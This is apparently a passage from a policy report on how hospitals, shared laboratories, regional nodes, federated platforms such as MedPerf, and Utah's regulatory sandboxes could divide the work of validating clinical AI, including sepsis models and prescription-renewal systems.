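Much of this would suit a sepsis model. The developer or a shared laboratory would do one large study, and each hospital would run a smaller check. Hospitals would have to check the alert threshold, much as laboratories check normal values, because the right threshold for the Epic model varied so much between hospitals. A fine-tuned model would count as a modified test, so all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study would have had to do the longer study.

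The analogy is weakest on reference materials. A laboratory can buy a sample with a dangerously high potassium level whenever it needs one, but a hospital has to wait for patients to develop sepsis, and doctors then have to agree on who had it. Awais and Rehman note the same limit when they compare AI testing with antibiograms, which summarise how well antibiotics work against a hospital's local bacteria. Laboratories measure resistance with standardised methods, whereas the labels used to judge AI may be late, subjective or inconsistently recorded.

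A hospital could imitate the daily controls by running the model every morning on the same 200 old records. This would quickly reveal a change to the model or some software faults, but not a change in the patients, because the records stay the same. The federal rules allow for tests that have no control materials, if the laboratory has another way to detect immediate errors and follow performance over time. For a sepsis model, the hospital could count alerts every day and review a sample of charts every month.

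Blood tests are also more stable and narrower in use than AI systems. Reagents arrive in numbered lots, so the laboratory knows when it opens a new one, but a developer may update an online model without telling anyone. The rules for blood tests cover only whether the laboratory measures potassium correctly, not whether knowing the level helps the doctor. A sepsis score is a prediction about the patient, so it can't be checked against a substance in the blood, and it partly depends on what doctors have already ordered. A general-purpose assistant is even less like a blood test, because nobody can state in advance the range of questions it will answer.

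### Regional nodes for Nordic primary care

A family practice with three doctors can't run the validation described earlier for a hospital. Stummer and colleagues therefore propose regional "assurance nodes" to test generative AI for Nordic primary care. Instead of a new agency, the medicines agencies of the five Nordic countries and existing notified bodies would host the work. Primary-care research networks would supply cases, clinical approval and practices willing to try the products. Each node would test products in the languages local patients speak and on the illnesses family doctors see.

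The nodes would audit datasets, try to provoke the model into inventing facts, and watch real users work with it. They would report results separately by language, migration background, age, number of illnesses and local deprivation. Before testing, they would declare the largest acceptable gap between groups, and a model that widened an existing gap in care would fail for that reason alone. Any substantive version change would trigger a retest, regardless of when the last one took place. Between retests, the nodes would track incidents, drift and how often clinicians override the model.

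Vendors would pay fees into a common pool when they enter the market and when they update a model, and they would not choose their assessors. Stummer and colleagues want European money for shared test data and public money for monitoring after launch, which vendors have no incentive to fund. They also want all results published, including failures. These terms would correct two faults of CHAI's scheme, in which developers decided whether to take part and whether to publish.

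However, this is only a proposal and has no cost estimates. EU law currently lets the maker of a medical device choose its notified body, so assigning one would probably require changing the law. The retest rule also has a gap, because the vendor is the first to know that a model has changed, and if it pays a fee for each substantive update, it has a reason to describe its updates as minor.

Reporting by group would require many cases. If each of the five characteristics had only two categories, there would be 32 combinations. A node would need 9,600 correct answers for every version, based on the earlier calculation of 300 for each combination. It could report each characteristic separately with far fewer cases, but it might then miss that a model does badly only for elderly immigrants with several illnesses.

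### Shared tools and questions

Adopters can also share a testing method and each run it themselves. Awais and Rehman propose that each radiology department keep a performance profile of every AI tool it uses. The profile would have a common structure, with results by scanner, imaging protocol, patient group and alert threshold, but each department would fill it in from its own images and hold the results. The department would test the tool again whenever there was a new scanner, a software update, a changed protocol or a different mix of patients.

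A common template saves each department from designing its own profile and writing its own software, but every department still has to collect cases and establish the right answers. The template also can't give a small hospital more cases, and outsiders can't tell whether a hospital followed it carefully. Hospitals gain more if they also publish their results together, as the four health systems in the sepsis study did.

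US device rules could help determine when to retest. Awais and Rehman point to the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a developer specifies in advance which changes it may make and how it will validate them. A hospital that can read the plan would know which changes to expect and could prepare its own checks.

China's *MedBench v4* (2025), an online service for testing medical language models and agents, also shares the test questions. A hospital can download a random selection of questions, run its own system on them in a secure environment and upload the answers for scoring. The correct answers stay on the service's computers. Each submission is tied to one version of the system so that people can compare versions over time.

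This would let a hospital test an assistant with its own instructions and filters in place, which a test of the underlying model can't do. But the questions don't come from the hospital's patients. The service also receives only the answers, so it would be hard to tell if a vendor had uploaded answers from a better model or had a doctor correct them first.

### Sending the model to the hospitals

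In federated evaluation, each site runs the test on its own data and returns only the results. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for this. The organisers of a test first define the task, the measures and a program for preparing the data. Each hospital prepares its records with that program and keeps them. Developers package their models to run on any hospital's computers. The hospital can run the models offline, and it sends back only figures such as sensitivity.

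The platform's largest use was a competition between models that outline brain tumours on scans. It tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models did well on average at new sites, but that the worst results revealed failures tied to particular data. A hospital that saw only the average would miss these failures.

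The organisers design the test once, and every site has to label its own cases and run the models. The sites keep their records, and the organisers hold the combined results. Someone has to submit each new version for another run, but the platform does not require developers to do so. Later rounds should be much cheaper than the first because the prepared records can be reused, although they become less representative as patients and care change.

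Preparing comparable records is the main difficulty. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that MedPerf relies on data preparation programs written for each test and lacks a complete way to map the formats and meanings of data from different sites. This probably matters more for a sepsis model than for a brain-scan model, because a sepsis model uses many fields that hospitals record differently, such as the time of a blood test.

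Developers who send a model to dozens of sites also risk having it copied. The secure environments described earlier would reduce that risk. If customers can reach a model only through an interface, the hospital has to send patient data to the model instead. Karargyris and colleagues suggest using services that guarantee compliance with privacy law, but the records would still leave the hospital, which federated evaluation was supposed to prevent.

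Early users of MedPerf complained about thin documentation and poor error messages. The platform's developers have since rewritten the documentation, but hospitals without technical staff may still struggle to take part. Without them, the combined results will be weak evidence of how well AI systems work in similar hospitals.

### State sandboxes

A sandbox lets a company use a product that existing rules would obstruct, for a limited time and under supervision. Under the Utah Code, the state can sign an agreement that permits the use of an AI system despite a law or rule that might impede it. Both the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the field must sign. Agreements last up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

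Utah's first medical pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. In the first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the system may send renewals directly, and a physician reviews them soon afterwards. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to qualify for the second phase, which could have left many medicines with one case or none. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines.

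The main measure is how often physicians agree with the AI. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports the thresholds for another company, Legion. Legion's system needs more than 98% agreement in the first 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements. Even with four, the true disagreement rate could be about 4%. The system then needs 99% agreement over the next 1,000 cases before reviewers check only samples and incidents.

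High agreement can hide the errors that matter most. If physicians would refuse one renewal in a hundred, a system that approved every request would agree with them 99% of the time. The regulators therefore also need to know how the system handled the requests that should have been refused. For pilots that start new treatments, Utah requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions, such as pregnancy, where the system must block the request or pass it to a person. One of these pilots, for acne creams, began in September 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that its first stage covers 100 patients and its second 500.

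Companies send the state monthly reports, and the state says it verifies the key figures. It also publishes the agreements, including what each company must report. Companies must report a severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach to regulators within 24 hours, and any of these returns the system to full physician review. The office does not list a new version of the model as a trigger, which is an important omission if the developer updates the model during the pilot.

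There is little evidence so far. About three months after Doctronic's system went live, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that the state knew of no serious safety incidents but lacked robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison is fair, but physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may be more inclined to agree with it.

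In April 2026 the board nevertheless recommended suspending the pilot, because it thought renewals require a clinical reassessment. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician reviews every renewal. That review protects patients, but it means the pilot has not yet tested the system working alone. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in November.

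A sandbox can provide evidence from real patients before a product is widely adopted, but other states may not accept it. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created their own frameworks. Brian Anderson of CHAI told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules might decide smaller states are "not worth it". He also said nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm. A state can waive only its own rules, so a product that counts as a medical device still has to satisfy the FDA.

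### Which checks to share

The table shows one reasonable division of the work for a hospital, assuming that the laboratory publishes its results and the developer announces new versions.

| Check | Sepsis model | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Not relevant | Specialist laboratory, for each major version |
| Comparison of products | Shared laboratory, using one definition of sepsis | Shared laboratory, for a class of uses |
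| Accuracy at this hospital | Hospital, in a silent run; small hospitals pool cases | Hospital, for each approved use |
| Differences between patient groups | Federated test at many hospitals | Regional node, in the languages patients speak |
| Local settings | Hospital checks the alert threshold | Hospital checks its instructions and filters |
| Effect on staff | Hospital, in a pilot | Hospital, for each use that could harm a patient |
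| New version | Laboratory repeats its test; hospital reruns old records, then a short silent run | Laboratory repeats its tests; hospital reruns fixed questions for each risky use |
| New use | Hospital treats a new type of ward as a new test | Hospital samples conversations every quarter |
| Decision to stop | Hospital | Hospital |

For the sepsis model, more of the evidence about accuracy can come from outside the hospital, because every hospital uses the model for the same job. If a federated test found similar results at many varied sites, a hospital could reasonably run only a short local check. It would need a full local test if those results varied widely or if it had fine-tuned its copy.

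Sharing matters most for patient groups that are too small for one hospital to check. Twenty hospitals like the one in the earlier example would together see 240 sepsis cases a year in such a group, enough for a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the model performs similarly at all of them.

Each hospital has to check the assistant's accuracy itself, because each hospital chooses its own uses and instructions. Cases are much easier to find, since staff may produce hundreds of conversations a week, but somebody with the right expertise has to read them. A small hospital can limit that work by approving only a few uses, such as drafting letters, and blocking the rest where the software allows it.
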